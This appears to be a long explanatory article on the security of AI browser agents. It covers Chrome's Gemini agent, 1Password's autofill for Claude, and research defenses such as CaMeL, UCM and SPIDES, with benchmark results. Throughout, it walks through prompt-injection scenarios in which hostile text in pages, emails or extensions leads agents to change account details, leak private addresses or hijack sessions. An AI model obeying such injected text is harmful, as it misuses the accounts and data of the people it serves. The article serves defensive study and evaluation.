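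On July 30, Google connected auto browse to Gemini Spark, an agent that runs errands using a person's apps, chats and accounts. *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* (Coimbra and Dsilva, 2026) says that Spark can use logged-in accounts and saved passwords with the user's permission, and that Google protects it against prompt injection. PPC Land noted that the announcement gave no technical detail about that protection. Spark uses auto browse when it works through the user's own Chrome, so the critic and the origin limits presumably apply.

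Spark can also use a remote browser that runs on Google's computers, and may switch to it if the user's computer becomes unavailable partway through a task. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, when a site asks for a sign-in, a task in the remote browser pauses until the user takes over. The remote browser starts without the signed-in sessions that make the local one dangerous, but it gains a session each time the user signs in for it. Google has not said whether the critic and the origin sets also work in the remote browser.

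### Signing in without the password

If a task requires an account the user isn't signed in to, the agent can use Google Password Manager through a feature called agentic autofill. Gemini asks the user for permission, and the password manager then provides the saved login to the site. Parker says the model has no direct access to stored passwords, and Google's help page says the password manager does not share them with Gemini, which would keep a misled model from revealing them.

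Once a password is filled in, it is also on the page, where an agent might read it. In the Washington study, Gemini did not report what was in a password field. Both the vault and the field need protection, since hiding the vault would achieve little if the agent could read the password from the form.

Neither protects the account after sign-in, when the agent can read messages or change an address without knowing the password.

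Google may also let Gemini help change passwords. In August 2026, Android Authority found an experiment in Canary, Chrome's earliest test version, that offered to have Gemini replace weak and reused passwords. The attempt ended in an error. The feature could be very useful, but the agent would be starting the kind of change that locked the owner out in the 1Password attack, so Chrome would need to verify that the user had asked for it.

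### When permission outlasts the task

Permission for Gemini to sign in to a site can last beyond the task that needed it. Chrome's password settings list the sites where the user has allowed Gemini to sign in automatically, under the heading "Gemini can sign in for you". A site stays on the list until the user deletes it, and Google mentions no expiry date.

Suppose that in March someone lets Gemini sign in to an electricity supplier to fetch a bill. In September they ask it to compare tariffs, and hostile text on a comparison site causes the planner to open the supplier's account and change the contact details. The gating function would probably allow the supplier's site because it is relevant to tariffs. Chrome can then sign in without the permission prompt it would have shown in March, because the user has already agreed.

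The critic might still veto the change, and Gemini is supposed to ask before it modifies the user's data. But the user has lost an unusually good chance to notice that something is wrong. Someone who only wants to compare prices can easily see that a request to sign in is odd. A later request to submit a form is harder to judge when the agent has already submitted several for good reasons.

A standing permission also weakens LayerX's advice to revoke an agent's access when a task is finished. Signing out ends the session, but the agent can start a new one if the site is still on the list. To shut the agent out, the user has to sign out and also delete the permission, in a settings menu that few people are likely to open after paying a bill.

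The danger this permission adds depends on the site. Many shops and mailboxes keep people signed in for weeks, so the agent could have used those accounts without it. The permission matters more on sites that end sessions after a few minutes to protect people who walk away from the screen. Some of these are banks and medical portals. Chrome asks for confirmation before the agent opens one, but only if the site is on Google's list, which may not include a small pension fund.

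Standing permissions spare people repeated prompts, but there are options between asking every time and never asking again. 1Password's approval for Claude, for example, lasts for one session. Chrome could let a permission lapse after a few months without use, which would add no prompts for regular users.

### Confirmations and the work log

In Chrome, Gemini prepares some sensitive steps for the user to approve. Google lists starting a task, sending a message, submitting a form, scheduling an event and changing the user's data in this group. Gemini may ask the user to take over other steps, such as completing a payment, accepting terms of service or creating an account. Taking over is safer because the user sees the real page, with its price and address, instead of a summary in a prompt.

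Chrome's most dependable confirmation is the one before its agent visits a banking or medical site. Chromium's code checks the address against a list and allows the visit, blocks it or asks the user, regardless of the model's assessment of the site. The check covers only the sites on the list, and Google's examples of sensitive sites don't include email.

Chrome is less certain to stop before a purchase or message, because it has to recognize that a click will send money or text. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" before such actions. The help page says that Gemini "aims to ask", and lists completing a purchase without permission among Gemini's possible mistakes. Berschadski tells business customers that Chrome requires explicit human approval before any high-stakes action, but it is safer to rely on the more cautious wording from Parker and the help page.

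The work log lists each step as the agent takes it, and the user can pause the task, take it over or stop it. Chrome's browsing history also marks the pages the agent opened. The log can't block anything, so it helps during an attack only if someone is watching. Afterwards, the log and the history would help the user work out which sites were involved and which accounts to check.

If the user stops the browsing in Chrome's side panel during a Spark task, Gemini may continue the task in the remote browser or with another tool. To cancel the task, the user has to stop it in Spark. Someone alarmed by what the agent has just done could easily miss the difference.

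Google calls monitoring the most important way to reduce risk and says its safeguards do not guarantee protection. It also holds users responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including unexpected purchases. That is a lot to ask of people who use the agent to free their attention for other things. Subscribers to Google's most expensive plan can start up to 200 tasks a day and run several at once, and nobody can follow that many logs closely.

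### Rewards and the lack of outside tests

Google will pay researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach of these limits. The Hacker News lists three kinds of injection that qualify: those that make the agent take a harmful action without confirmation, those that make it send out sensitive data without giving the user a real opportunity to refuse, and those that get past a safeguard that should have stopped them.

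Apart from the money, the rules are useful because they commit Google to treating such failures as security flaws. Zenity found that some other vendors regarded similar behavior as intended. Under Google's rules, a researcher who gets the agent to act without a required confirmation doesn't have to argue that this is a security flaw.

Google also tests the agent itself. Its automated system builds malicious sites in a sandbox, starting with attacks written by security researchers and using language models to produce variations. It gives priority to hostile text in advertisements and social media posts, which can reach many people, and to attacks that could make users lose money or logins. Parker says engineers use the attack success rate to see whether each change to Chrome makes the agent safer. Google's announcements about Chrome give no figures, though, unlike Anthropic's system cards.

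No independent test of the critic or the Agent Origin Sets appears to be public. The Washington study came closest, but it did not measure how often the critic vetoed a harmful action or how often the gating function admitted the wrong site. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes research that included Chrome's agent, but that research concerned malicious extensions rather than hostile text on a page.

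Researchers may have found flaws despite the lack of public reports. Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* says that most security reports become public 14 weeks after developers fix the flaw. In early December 2026, details of a flaw that was unfixed or had been fixed in September would usually still be confidential.

An informative test would measure each layer separately. A tester could assume that the planner has already been misled, as Roesner and Kohlbrenner did, and count how often the gating function admits an irrelevant site or the critic approves a harmful action. The test should also include ordinary tasks, since a critic that vetoed everything would score perfectly on attacks. Google could run it most easily, because outsiders see only the final result.

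## 1Password for Claude: signing in without showing the agent the password

1Password for Claude, which Cohen and Culea announced in July 2026, also uses agentic autofill, so the model never receives the password. It connects products from two companies, 1Password and Anthropic, whereas Google makes both Chrome's agent and the password manager that signs it in. 1Password has explained this connection in much more detail than Google has explained its own.

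Before 1Password for Claude, a user whose agent reached a sign-in page could either give it the password or sign in by hand. A password typed into the chat becomes part of the model's context, where hostile text on a later page might get the agent to reveal it. The password may also be copied elsewhere without an attacker. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) warns that this may happen to anything in a model's context, though the paper is about the keys that programs use rather than website passwords.

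1Password first built agentic autofill for browsers in the cloud. Wang (2025), in *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser*, announced a version for Browserbase, which runs remote browsers for AI agents. The user approved each request, and 1Password sent the login through an encrypted channel to a copy of its extension in the remote browser. The Claude version works in the user's own browser. It came nine months after the Browserbase version, although The Next Web's *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords* repeats 1Password's claim that the Claude version was the first browser integration of its kind.

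### From request to sign-in

Before Claude can use 1Password to sign in to Amazon and check an order, the user needs a Mac with both companies' desktop apps and browser extensions. They must also pair the two desktop apps once for each 1Password account. According to 1Password's security documentation, its app uses the operating system's code-signing check to identify the program requesting to pair. Claude's app must have a valid signature, appear on 1Password's list of trusted partners and come from Anthropic's verified Apple developer team, so another program can't pair just by calling itself Claude. 1Password then shows a prompt naming the app and the account, and the user confirms.

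Pairing only allows Claude to make requests. Each time an agent session starts, Claude's app gives 1Password an identifier for it, and 1Password creates cryptographic keys for that session. Every later request must include proof that it comes from a session with such keys. If one session is checking an order while another sorts invoices, a login the user approves for the first is unavailable to the second.

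On Amazon's sign-in page, Claude requests a login for the site and can add a short reason. 1Password treats the whole request as untrusted, which is sensible because hostile text on a page may have influenced it. 1Password uses the request only to search for matching logins, and shows it to the user as plain text so that the request can't imitate 1Password's own interface.

The 1Password desktop app then opens a prompt with the matching login already selected. The user can approve it, choose a different one, add others or refuse. Anthropic says the user confirms the choice with biometrics, such as a fingerprint. An agent confined to a browser tab can't click in this window or supply a fingerprint, so an approval there is better evidence of a human decision than a click on a web page.

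After the user approves, the app encrypts the login and sends it to the 1Password extension through a relay on the same computer. The relay cannot read or change the message. The extension keeps the login encrypted in memory and never writes it to disk.

Domain matching still applies, whatever Claude put in its request. If Claude has followed hostile text to an imitation of Amazon, the user may well approve the request, but the extension won't fill in anything.

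On the real site, the password has to be in the form briefly, and Claude could read it there, as it did in the Washington study. Claude therefore stops reading and tracking the page during an agentic fill until 1Password reports a result. 1Password fills in the login, submits the form and checks that the submission went through. If it didn't, 1Password clears everything it filled in before reporting the failure. In both cases, the password should be gone from the form when Claude starts reading the page again.

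This pause depends on Anthropic's software as well as 1Password's. If ordinary code in Claude's harness carries out the pause, text on a web page can't cause the model to skip it. But 1Password can't impose the same pause on an agent whose maker hasn't agreed to it, which is one reason the design needs a list of trusted partners.

### What each part receives

| Part of the system | What it receives | How long it keeps it |
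|---|---|---|
| Claude | Titles, usernames or email addresses, and saved websites of approved items; success or failure of each step | 1Password sets no limit |
| Relay on the Mac | Encrypted messages | Only passes them on |
| 1Password extension | Approved logins, encrypted in memory | Until the session ends, nine hours at most |
| Website | Username, password and any one-time code | Outside 1Password's control |

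Claude receives about as much information as 1Password's ordinary suggestions display on a page. A username is of some use to an attacker, but Claude can list only the items that the user has approved, so a misled agent can't use the list to find out where else the user has accounts.

The extension deletes its copies when the agent signals that the task is complete or when the browser closes. An agent that gets stuck or follows an attacker's instructions might not send that signal, in which case the nine-hour limit applies. That is slightly longer than the eight hours that 1Password could stay unlocked in the attack on Comet. But the exposure is far smaller, because Comet could reach the whole vault, while Claude can use only the approved logins on their own sites.

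*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, recommends credentials that are short-lived and tied to a single task. An attacker who misleads the agent then has little time and little access, but the user has to sign in more often. 1Password comes close to this when the task is short. In a session that runs all day, an approval given in the morning may still work in the afternoon.

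The user approves the release of a login to a session, not each use of it, so one approval may cover several sign-ins to the same site. 1Password says approvals don't carry over, so a new session requires a new prompt. It records every release in the account's item usage history, where the user can look for any they don't remember.

One-time codes work the same way if 1Password generates them. Cohen and Culea give the example of a business owner who asks Claude for a revenue summary from Stripe, a payments company, and gets it without handling the second sign-in step. Because 1Password then supplies both the password and the code, the owner's approval has to serve as the independent check. 1Password doesn't store codes that a site sends by email, like the one stolen in Brave's demonstration, so the user has to enter the code or give the agent access to the mailbox.

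### Why 1Password disappears from the tab

1Password normally puts suggestions on the page, and clicking one can fill in a login. An agent that controls the page could click one too, skipping the request and the approval. Agentic Mode prevents this by removing 1Password's suggestions, notifications and offers to save a password from any tab the agent controls. This is a hard boundary because the page no longer contains any 1Password elements for the agent to click.

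1Password's setup guide says that while Claude is in control, users also can't interact with the 1Password extension or use it to sign in to other sites. The guide says they have to close the group of tabs Claude is using to regain access, but Anthropic says they can open the extension and cancel the task there. Someone who gives Claude a long job and keeps working in another tab will probably notice the inconvenience more than the protection.

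### The risks 1Password accepts

The Next Web quotes Joe Supan, who covers password managers for CNET. He would normally be very wary of letting an agent near a password manager, but he thought the safeguards looked good, especially the biometric check. The Next Web adds that nobody yet knows whether the design will withstand the kind of injection attacks that have worked on AI browsers. Most public information about the design comes from 1Password, which does list the risks it accepts.

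One exception to these protections is a compromised Mac. An attacker who can run code on it as the user or an administrator can interfere with all of them. 1Password makes the same exception for its ordinary apps.

An attacker who controlled the Claude app could send requests for logins, because after pairing, 1Password relies on the app to identify its sessions correctly. The user would still have to approve each release in a prompt that named Claude. That is an obstacle, but someone who uses Claude every day expects such prompts.

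The two risks can also combine. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) reports that researchers used browser extensions to approve prompts and run code through Claude's desktop app. Approving a prompt in Claude's app doesn't approve one in 1Password's, but 1Password doesn't promise protection against an attacker who can run code as the user.

1Password also can't control what happens to a password after the website receives it. The site and any script on the sign-in page can read it, just as they can when a person types it. Filling in the password only on matching pages and submitting it immediately reduce this risk, but no password manager can remove it.

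The last risk is whatever the agent does after it has signed in. 1Password leaves that to the agent's own safeguards.

### The account behind the password

Once Claude has signed in to a website, it can use the account without the password. If Claude signs in to a mailbox with approval and hostile text in an email then misleads it, the attacker may get emails from the mailbox even though all of 1Password's checks worked correctly.

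Bitwarden similarly argues that when agents work inside existing sessions, security teams should worry less about whether an agent holds credentials than about whether it can do more than the user intended. Notebookcheck reports that in August 2026, weeks after 1Password for Claude came out, Zenity Labs showed that attackers could use ordinary content, such as an email or a calendar invitation, to take over five agents, including Claude in Chrome.

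Hiding the password still limits the damage. A thief who has the password can sign in from anywhere, return later and try the same password on other sites. An attacker who has only misled the agent can act only through that browser and session, and loses access when the session ends unless the agent has already made a lasting change, such as replacing the account's recovery address.

The website's session can also outlast 1Password's approval. Cohen and Culea say that access ends when the task is complete. That is true of the login 1Password released, but the shop may keep the browser signed in for weeks. When Claude next visits, it won't need a password, so 1Password won't show the user an approval request. The user has to sign out of the site to end Claude's access to the account. In Chrome, by contrast, the agent's permission to sign in can outlast the session.

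Whether agentic autofill makes someone safer depends on what they would have done without it. Wang says people often typed credentials straight into AI apps to keep a task moving, and autofill is clearly safer for them. Others would have stopped at the sign-in page and done the job themselves, and they now give the agent access to an account it would not otherwise have entered. 1Password calls the design a "zero-exposure architecture", which fairly describes how it treats the password, but a customer could easily take the phrase as a promise about the account.

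A misled agent could also do far more harm in some accounts than in others, even though the prompt looks much the same for each. In the audiobook shop, Cohen and Culea's other example, it could waste a credit. In the Stripe account, it could see a company's revenue and perhaps move money. 1Password now advises people to consider both the task and the account before they approve a sign-in.

### When another extension controls the agent

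Browser extensions are a separate threat, because an attacker who controls one can sometimes command the agent directly instead of misleading it through a page. In the BragJack research, published in September 2026, Gal Weizman of the company Forever Security used one extension to hijack AI assistants in five products. The Hacker News lists what the extension could do in each and what the vendors paid for the reports:

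| Product | Control the agent | Read local files | Take screenshots | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live in Chrome | No | Yes | Yes | $7,000 |
| Comet | Yes | Yes | Yes | $7,000 |
| Microsoft Edge | Yes | No | No | $5,000 |
| Opera Neon | Yes | No | No | $900 |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | No | No | $600 |

Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw on July 2. Both flaws have entries in the public register of software vulnerabilities. The findings on Comet, Opera Neon and Claude have no entries and rest on Forever Security's own account, although all three vendors paid for them. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, blames too little separation, in all five products, between ordinary extensions and a powerful agent in the same browser.

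These were demonstrations, and they required the attacker's extension to be running already in the victim's browser. However, people do install harmful extensions. In the same month, TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (2026) reported that researchers had identified 19 malicious extensions for Chrome and Edge.

The 1Password and Claude extensions exchange messages through a standard browser feature. 1Password designed the connection on the assumption that any other extension might try to use that feature too. It therefore rejects every call without proof that it belongs to an enrolled agent session, so a malicious extension can't get a login by posing as Claude.

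The proof identifies the session but not who is directing it. If an extension takes control of the real agent, as in Weizman's demonstration, the agent's requests may come with valid keys. The user then has to notice that something is wrong. That should be easy if an approval prompt appears when they haven't given Claude a task, but it is much harder during a task that involves signing in. Once the user approves a login, the extension can direct the agent inside the account.

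Claude's pause doesn't stop other extensions either. One with permission to read the page could see the password while it is in the form, as it could when a person signs in. Users can reduce both dangers by keeping few extensions in the browser where the agent works.

### Other agents and other password managers

1Password has begun to offer the same design to other agents through 1Password for Agents, which it announced on October 22 (1Password, 2026). McNeal (2026) reports in *1Password's new solution mitigates the security risks of AI agent account access* that the product works first with Meta's Muse and the Grok bot. Perplexity is among the companies working on later connections, so Comet users may eventually get something similar, but 1Password has not said which Perplexity product it will cover.

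The approval rules may be looser for some of these agents. 1Password promises Claude's users a new prompt for each session, but says that how often it asks for approval "may vary by integration". A second agent that someone connects may therefore not have the same limits as the first.

Google Password Manager signs in Chrome's agent on the same principle. Bitwarden is still developing its version, a toolkit it announced in March, according to TechIntelPro's *Bitwarden Introduces Agent Access SDK to Secure AI Agent Credential Access* (2026). Like 1Password, Bitwarden encrypts the exchange and has the user approve each credential. Bitwarden's *Stop giving AI agents the keys to everything* describes the toolkit as a very early test version and advises people to try it with sample data only.

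Bitwarden's toolkit works mainly from the command line. After the user approves a request, it starts a program and gives it the secret. This suits a script that needs a key for an online service, but the secret stays private only if the program doesn't output it where the model can read it. 1Password's extension avoids that problem by filling in the form itself and clearing it after a failure. Bitwarden also planned a browser extension and a connection to Browserbase, which would make its design more like 1Password's.

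Phi Browser, which coding agents can operate, has already built a password manager for agents on top of Bitwarden. According to Phi Browser's *Agent Password Manager*, users can approve a request for a limited time or choose "Always". Choosing "Always" has the same drawback as the lasting permissions in Chrome.

1Password for Claude doesn't support passkeys, which many sites now offer instead of passwords. A passkey is a cryptographic key that proves the user's identity without sending the site a secret that a thief could reuse. Copes's *How AI agents can log in without seeing your passwords* also describes passkeys as an obstacle for agents. A user who has switched to a passkey for better security may have to sign in by hand before Claude can continue, or go back to a password.

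*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes giving agents their own credentials, tied to a particular piece of hardware so that a stolen copy wouldn't work elsewhere. It mostly covers coding agents, but the idea could also help with ordinary websites. When 1Password fills in the owner's password, the site can't distinguish the agent from the owner, so it gives the agent all the owner's rights. A site that recognized the agent's own credential could let the agent check an order but not change the delivery address.

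## Labelling page content as trusted or untrusted

1Password for Claude keeps the password out of the model's context. Several research systems try to keep out all page content written by strangers, and one of them also keeps out the user's private data. Code can enforce this kind of separation, but only if each part of the page is first labelled as trusted or untrusted.

### Two models, only one of which can act

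The basic design predates today's agentic browsers. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing an assistant between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, such as email, but is never given untrusted text. The quarantined model processes untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes messages between them.

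If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch it. The controller stores the email in a variable and gives the privileged model only the variable's name. The privileged model then sends a command to summarize that variable. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the controller stores it in a second variable and shows it to the user. Hostile text in the email could corrupt the summary, but it couldn't make the system send or delete anything, because the quarantined model that reads the email has no tools.

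Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one bug that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

The design also had a flaw that Willison had missed. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and Bob's email address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the steps correctly, but the quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address. Someone who can write in the notes could make it return an address of their choosing, and the assistant would send the document there while still following the original plan.

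Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes how Google DeepMind's CaMeL system deals with this. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program before the system reads any untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its source and with who may read it. Bob's address is therefore tagged as coming from the notes. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a later system based on CaMeL, presents the security policies as functions that receive a proposed tool call and the tags on its inputs, then return "allow" or "deny". A policy for email might allow known addresses and ask the user about any others. Willison sees the need to write and maintain such policies as CaMeL's main weakness.

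Security researchers call this approach information-flow control, and it dates from the 1970s. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that the labels usually record two properties. Integrity is whether the data is trusted or an outsider could have influenced it, and confidentiality is who may see it. When software combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label for each property. For example, a summary of a trusted document and an untrusted one is untrusted, and only people who may read both documents may read the summary.

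Costa, Köpf and colleagues applied this to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. In May 2026, Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* that developers could use FIDES in its Agent Framework. Developers can therefore already use such labels for agents that work through programming tools, but applying them in browsers is harder.

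### Why a web page is harder

A tool that sends email does only that, and software can work out an email's labels from its sender and recipients. A browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, whose effects depend on the page. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) gives an example in which the same click command on a shop's page could complete a purchase, reply to a stranger's review or open an advertisement. An attacker may have written part of the page, so a defense that reads it to determine what a click will do may be exposed to the attacker's text too.

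The browser can identify each page's origin, but the origin is too coarse to show which content on the page to trust. A shop's product page can show the owner's price, a customer's review and the user's saved card, all from one origin. Software that trusts the whole origin can let a review trigger a purchase, while software that distrusts it has to ask the user about nearly every step.

Planning everything in advance, as CaMeL does, also works poorly on the web, because an agent often can't tell what to click until it has seen the page. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. No program written beforehand can specify the steps, because they depend on what the to-do list contains.

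### Placeholders for strangers' text

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, July 2026) describes Untrusted Content Masking (UCM), which lets the agent look at the page and plan as it goes, but hides the untrusted parts first. The site's owner marks every element whose content they can't vouch for, such as reviews, comments and listings from outside sellers. Before the agent sees the page, code replaces each marked element with a placeholder that shows only a name and number, such as "review 3". The agent still sees the menus, buttons and prices, and it knows where the reviews are. Because the code changes the page before the browser draws it, UCM also works for agents that use screenshots.

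Some tasks depend on the hidden text, such as finding out from a review whether a jacket runs small. The agent names a placeholder, asks a question about it and specifies the type of answer: yes or no, a whole number, a decimal, a date, or one choice from a list. An isolated model reads the review and answers, and code passes the answer on only if it fits that type. Hostile text in the review might make the isolated model answer "yes" instead of "no", but a "yes" can't carry an instruction to open the user's mailbox. The agent can ask about each element at most five times per task, and a list can have at most ten options.

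Nikolić and colleagues built ten websites to test this, including a bank, a mailbox, a shop and a forum, and wrote ten tasks for each. Half of the tasks needed information from untrusted text. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4) completed about as many tasks with the placeholders as without. The median cost per task was 1.05 to 1.84 times as high with the placeholders, depending on the model and the kind of task. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, which Nikolić and colleagues attribute to less clutter on the page.

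They also tested the agents on 41 kinds of task on GitLab after labeling its pages by hand. The agents completed most of them but failed where the answer was free text from a hidden element, such as the names of a project's three main contributors, because none of the permitted types can carry a name the agent doesn't already know. When the isolated model could also return text the user had approved, the agents did as well as they had without the defense.

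In a separate test on GitLab with 12 attack goals, no attack succeeded against UCM. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because attacks on the same agent with no defense succeeded only 17% of the time, even after the researchers had strengthened them. The test used Claude Sonnet 4, an older model than the three in the main experiments. UCM's design is better evidence for it, because if the labels are right, the agent never receives an attacker's sentence, however persuasive.

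The design doesn't stop false answers, the flaw that CaMeL addressed in Willison's original pattern. When Nikolić and colleagues let a simulated attacker choose any answer of the right type, the agent could act on the wrong GitLab project or add the wrong person to a project. They call most of the weaknesses they found this way nuisances rather than security problems, and suggest extra policies or user confirmation for the rest.

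### Labels for writers and readers

UCM records who may have influenced a piece of text but not who may see it. SPIDES, which Microsoft researchers and others published in October 2026, records both. Egor Zverev is a lead author of both papers.

In SPIDES, the user keeps a list of sites whose owners they trust. Those owners label the elements of their pages. An integrity label marks an element as trusted or untrusted, and a reader label lists who may receive the element's content, either everyone or the user and particular origins. Elements inside a labeled element inherit its label. SPIDES treats everything on sites not on the user's list as untrusted and public, regardless of any labels.

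The harness also keeps a label for the agent's context, which starts as trusted and public. If showing the agent some content would make that label stricter, the harness shows it a variable instead. At the start of a task, this hides both a stranger's review and the user's card details. To use a variable's content, the agent can either send the variable to an isolated model, whose answer stays hidden in another variable, or reveal the content to itself. Revealing untrusted text makes the context untrusted, and revealing private data limits who may read the context. Neither change can be undone during the task.

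With the first method, an agent could have the isolated model summarize the Reddit comments from Brave's attack on Comet, without reading them itself. The harness would then show the summary to the user. UCM requires the user's approval for this, because a summary is free text.

Before each action, the harness applies one or both of two rules:

- Trusted Action: neither the agent's context nor the data it is about to use contains anything untrusted.
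- Permitted Flow: the target origin is an authorized reader of both the data and the context. In symbols, target ∈ R(argument) ∩ R(context), where R is the set of readers.

SPIDES lets the agent type into a form without submitting it if either rule holds. On a trusted site, where the user may have an account, clicking, submitting or opening a page requires Trusted Action. On other sites, either rule is enough for those actions too. If an action fails its test, SPIDES asks the user to approve it. SPIDES always blocks the agent from running its own code in a page, because nobody can tell beforehand what the code will do.

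### A password, a review and two sites

Suppose the agent has a password for shop.com stored in a variable. The password is trusted, and its readers are the user and shop.com. Shop.com is on the user's list of trusted sites. The agent hasn't revealed anything yet, so its context is trusted and public.

If the agent types the password into shop.com's sign-in form, both rules hold because the context and password are trusted and shop.com is one of the password's readers. Clicking "Sign in" requires Trusted Action, which also holds.

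Suppose the agent first reveals a customer's review. The review is public, so the context's readers don't change, but the context becomes untrusted and Trusted Action fails from then on. The agent can still type the password at shop.com, because the site is among the readers of both the password and the context, but it can't click "Sign in" without the user's approval, since the review may have influenced that decision. If the agent goes to an unknown site instead, both rules fail, so it needs approval even to type the password there.

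| Step | Before revealing the review | After revealing the review |
|---|---|---|
| Type the password at shop.com | Allowed | Allowed |
| Click "Sign in" at shop.com | Allowed | User must approve |
| Type the password at an unknown site | Allowed | User must approve |

Surprisingly, the last entry in the middle column shows that SPIDES lets the agent type a shop.com password into an unknown site before it has revealed the review, because Trusted Action holds and typing needs only one rule. The reasoning is that no attacker can have influenced the decision, so it must reflect what the user wanted. That makes sense if the user wants to move private data to a new site, but it doesn't help a user who has mistaken a lookalike page for the shop or whose agent makes an error. A password manager that compares addresses would not fill in the password after either mistake.

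In practice, the agent might have to reveal some of the unknown site's text to navigate it, and SPIDES would then require approval. Combining SPIDES with agentic autofill would still be safer than relying on SPIDES alone to protect passwords.

Revealing the password itself would limit the context's readers to the user and shop.com. If the agent then revealed a review, it couldn't type anything into any other site without approval. The agent therefore has good reason to leave the password in its variable.

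### Is the same-origin policy worth restoring?

Wang and colleagues, who measured leaks between sites in Atlas and Comet, also built SOPGuard, a defense that applies the same-origin policy to the agent. It labels whatever the agent reads with the origin it came from, and the label carries over to anything the agent writes using that data. Before the agent writes the data into a page from another origin, SOPGuard stops and prompts the user. In Wang and colleagues' own benchmark, SOPGuard eliminated leaks between origins and slowed the browser by only about 2% to 6%.

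*SPIDES* argues that restoring the policy in this way is neither sufficient nor necessary for protecting users. It isn't sufficient because data can leak within one origin. In one test, a hostile direct message on an imitation social network led the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. The message, the address and the profile all had the same origin, so SOPGuard never asked the user, and the address leaked in all 25 runs. SPIDES let the agent type the address into the profile box, since the site was authorized to read it. But it prevented the leak in every run, because saving the profile required a click on a trusted site and the context was untrusted by then.

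Many transfers between sites are harmless, so separating origins isn't necessary either. Another task was to check a discount on a deals website against the regular price on a shopping search engine, which meant carrying a product's name from one site to the other. SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs, a total of 33 times. SPIDES didn't ask for approval in 21 of the runs and asked a total of nine times in the other four, but never merely because the name was moving to another site.

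These are two chosen cases, but the argument also fits earlier examples. Trail of Bits' rule about origins blocked the harmless transfer of a flight time but allowed the theft within Instagram. SPIDES should handle both correctly if the sites label their content properly. The flight time would be labelled trusted and public, so the agent could take it anywhere. Once the agent had revealed the attacker's message on Instagram, it would need approval to send a reply.

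The recovery-email case also depends on SPIDES's assumption that websites do nothing important with a form until someone submits it. Many sites save drafts as people type, which is usually harmless, but a site that published changes immediately would violate the assumption.

### The MicroNet test

To compare the defenses, the SPIDES researchers built MicroNet, a closed set of 28 linked websites with 470 pages, including a shop, a social network and a search engine. They labeled the content of 16 sites, including every site where the imaginary user had an account, and treated the other 12 as untrusted. MicroNet has 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which require moving information between sites. It also has 56 attacks, half aimed at stealing data and half at misusing the user's account. The hostile text comes from attackers' own websites, other users' posts and third-party frames such as advertisements.

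The test makes the harsh assumption that an attacker controls the output of any model that reads untrusted text. In 50 of the attacks, as soon as the agent's model received the hostile instructions, the researchers replaced its next actions with the attacker's. These results therefore don't depend on how well a model was trained to resist injection, and a better-worded attack wouldn't change them. The other six attacks planted false data instead of instructions. The researchers couldn't prepare the attacker's choices in advance for those, so they used the models' real answers.

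The researchers ran every test five times with each of five models, two from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra) and three from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5.5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). The table gives the lowest and highest averages among the models. The whole-number figures are calculated from the paper's breakdowns by type of attack and task.

| Defense | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
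| None | 57–96% | 58–91% |
| SOPGuard | 53.2–73.2% | 58–93% |
| UCM | 4.6–6.8% | 43–68% |
| SPIDES | 0% | 67.1–86.1% |

SOPGuard did badly here after a perfect score on its own benchmark because the two tests count different failures. Wang and colleagues counted only leaks from one origin to another, whereas MicroNet also counts leaks within an origin and actions that send no private data anywhere, such as an unwanted purchase.

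UCM stopped all 50 attacks that used instructions. It failed only against the six that used false data, which succeeded in 43% to 63% of attempts. Six scenarios are too few for a reliable rate, but Nikolić and colleagues had already described this weakness. UCM also completed far fewer tasks than agents with no defense, although it had completed almost as many on the ten sites built for its own evaluation. MicroNet's tasks seem to need free text more often than the tasks on those sites. When the SPIDES researchers gave UCM an isolated model that could write hidden free text, UCM completed more tasks and blocked every attack.

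That modified version of UCM matched SPIDES on security, so MicroNet doesn't show that reader labels are needed to stop attacks. SPIDES finished more tasks in this test because its agent can reveal hidden text when it has to and accept tighter rules afterwards.

SPIDES usually completed somewhat fewer tasks than an undefended agent. With GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, completion fell from about 88% to 77%. With Claude Opus 5.5, it rose from about 58% to 67% because Anthropic's safety classifiers sometimes blocked the undefended agent when its input contained login details or phishing messages, and SPIDES hid some of that material from the main model. The same gain is unlikely on tasks that don't trigger those classifiers.

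The extra model calls also cost money. The researchers estimate $0.37 to $1.42 per task with SPIDES, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 with no defense.

### Approvals from a perfect user

SPIDES averaged 1.84 approval requests per completed task, and SOPGuard averaged 0.22. The simulated user approved every request in the ordinary tasks and, in the attacks, refused every request that the attacker had influenced. For attacks that used false data, another AI model judged whether a request had been influenced.

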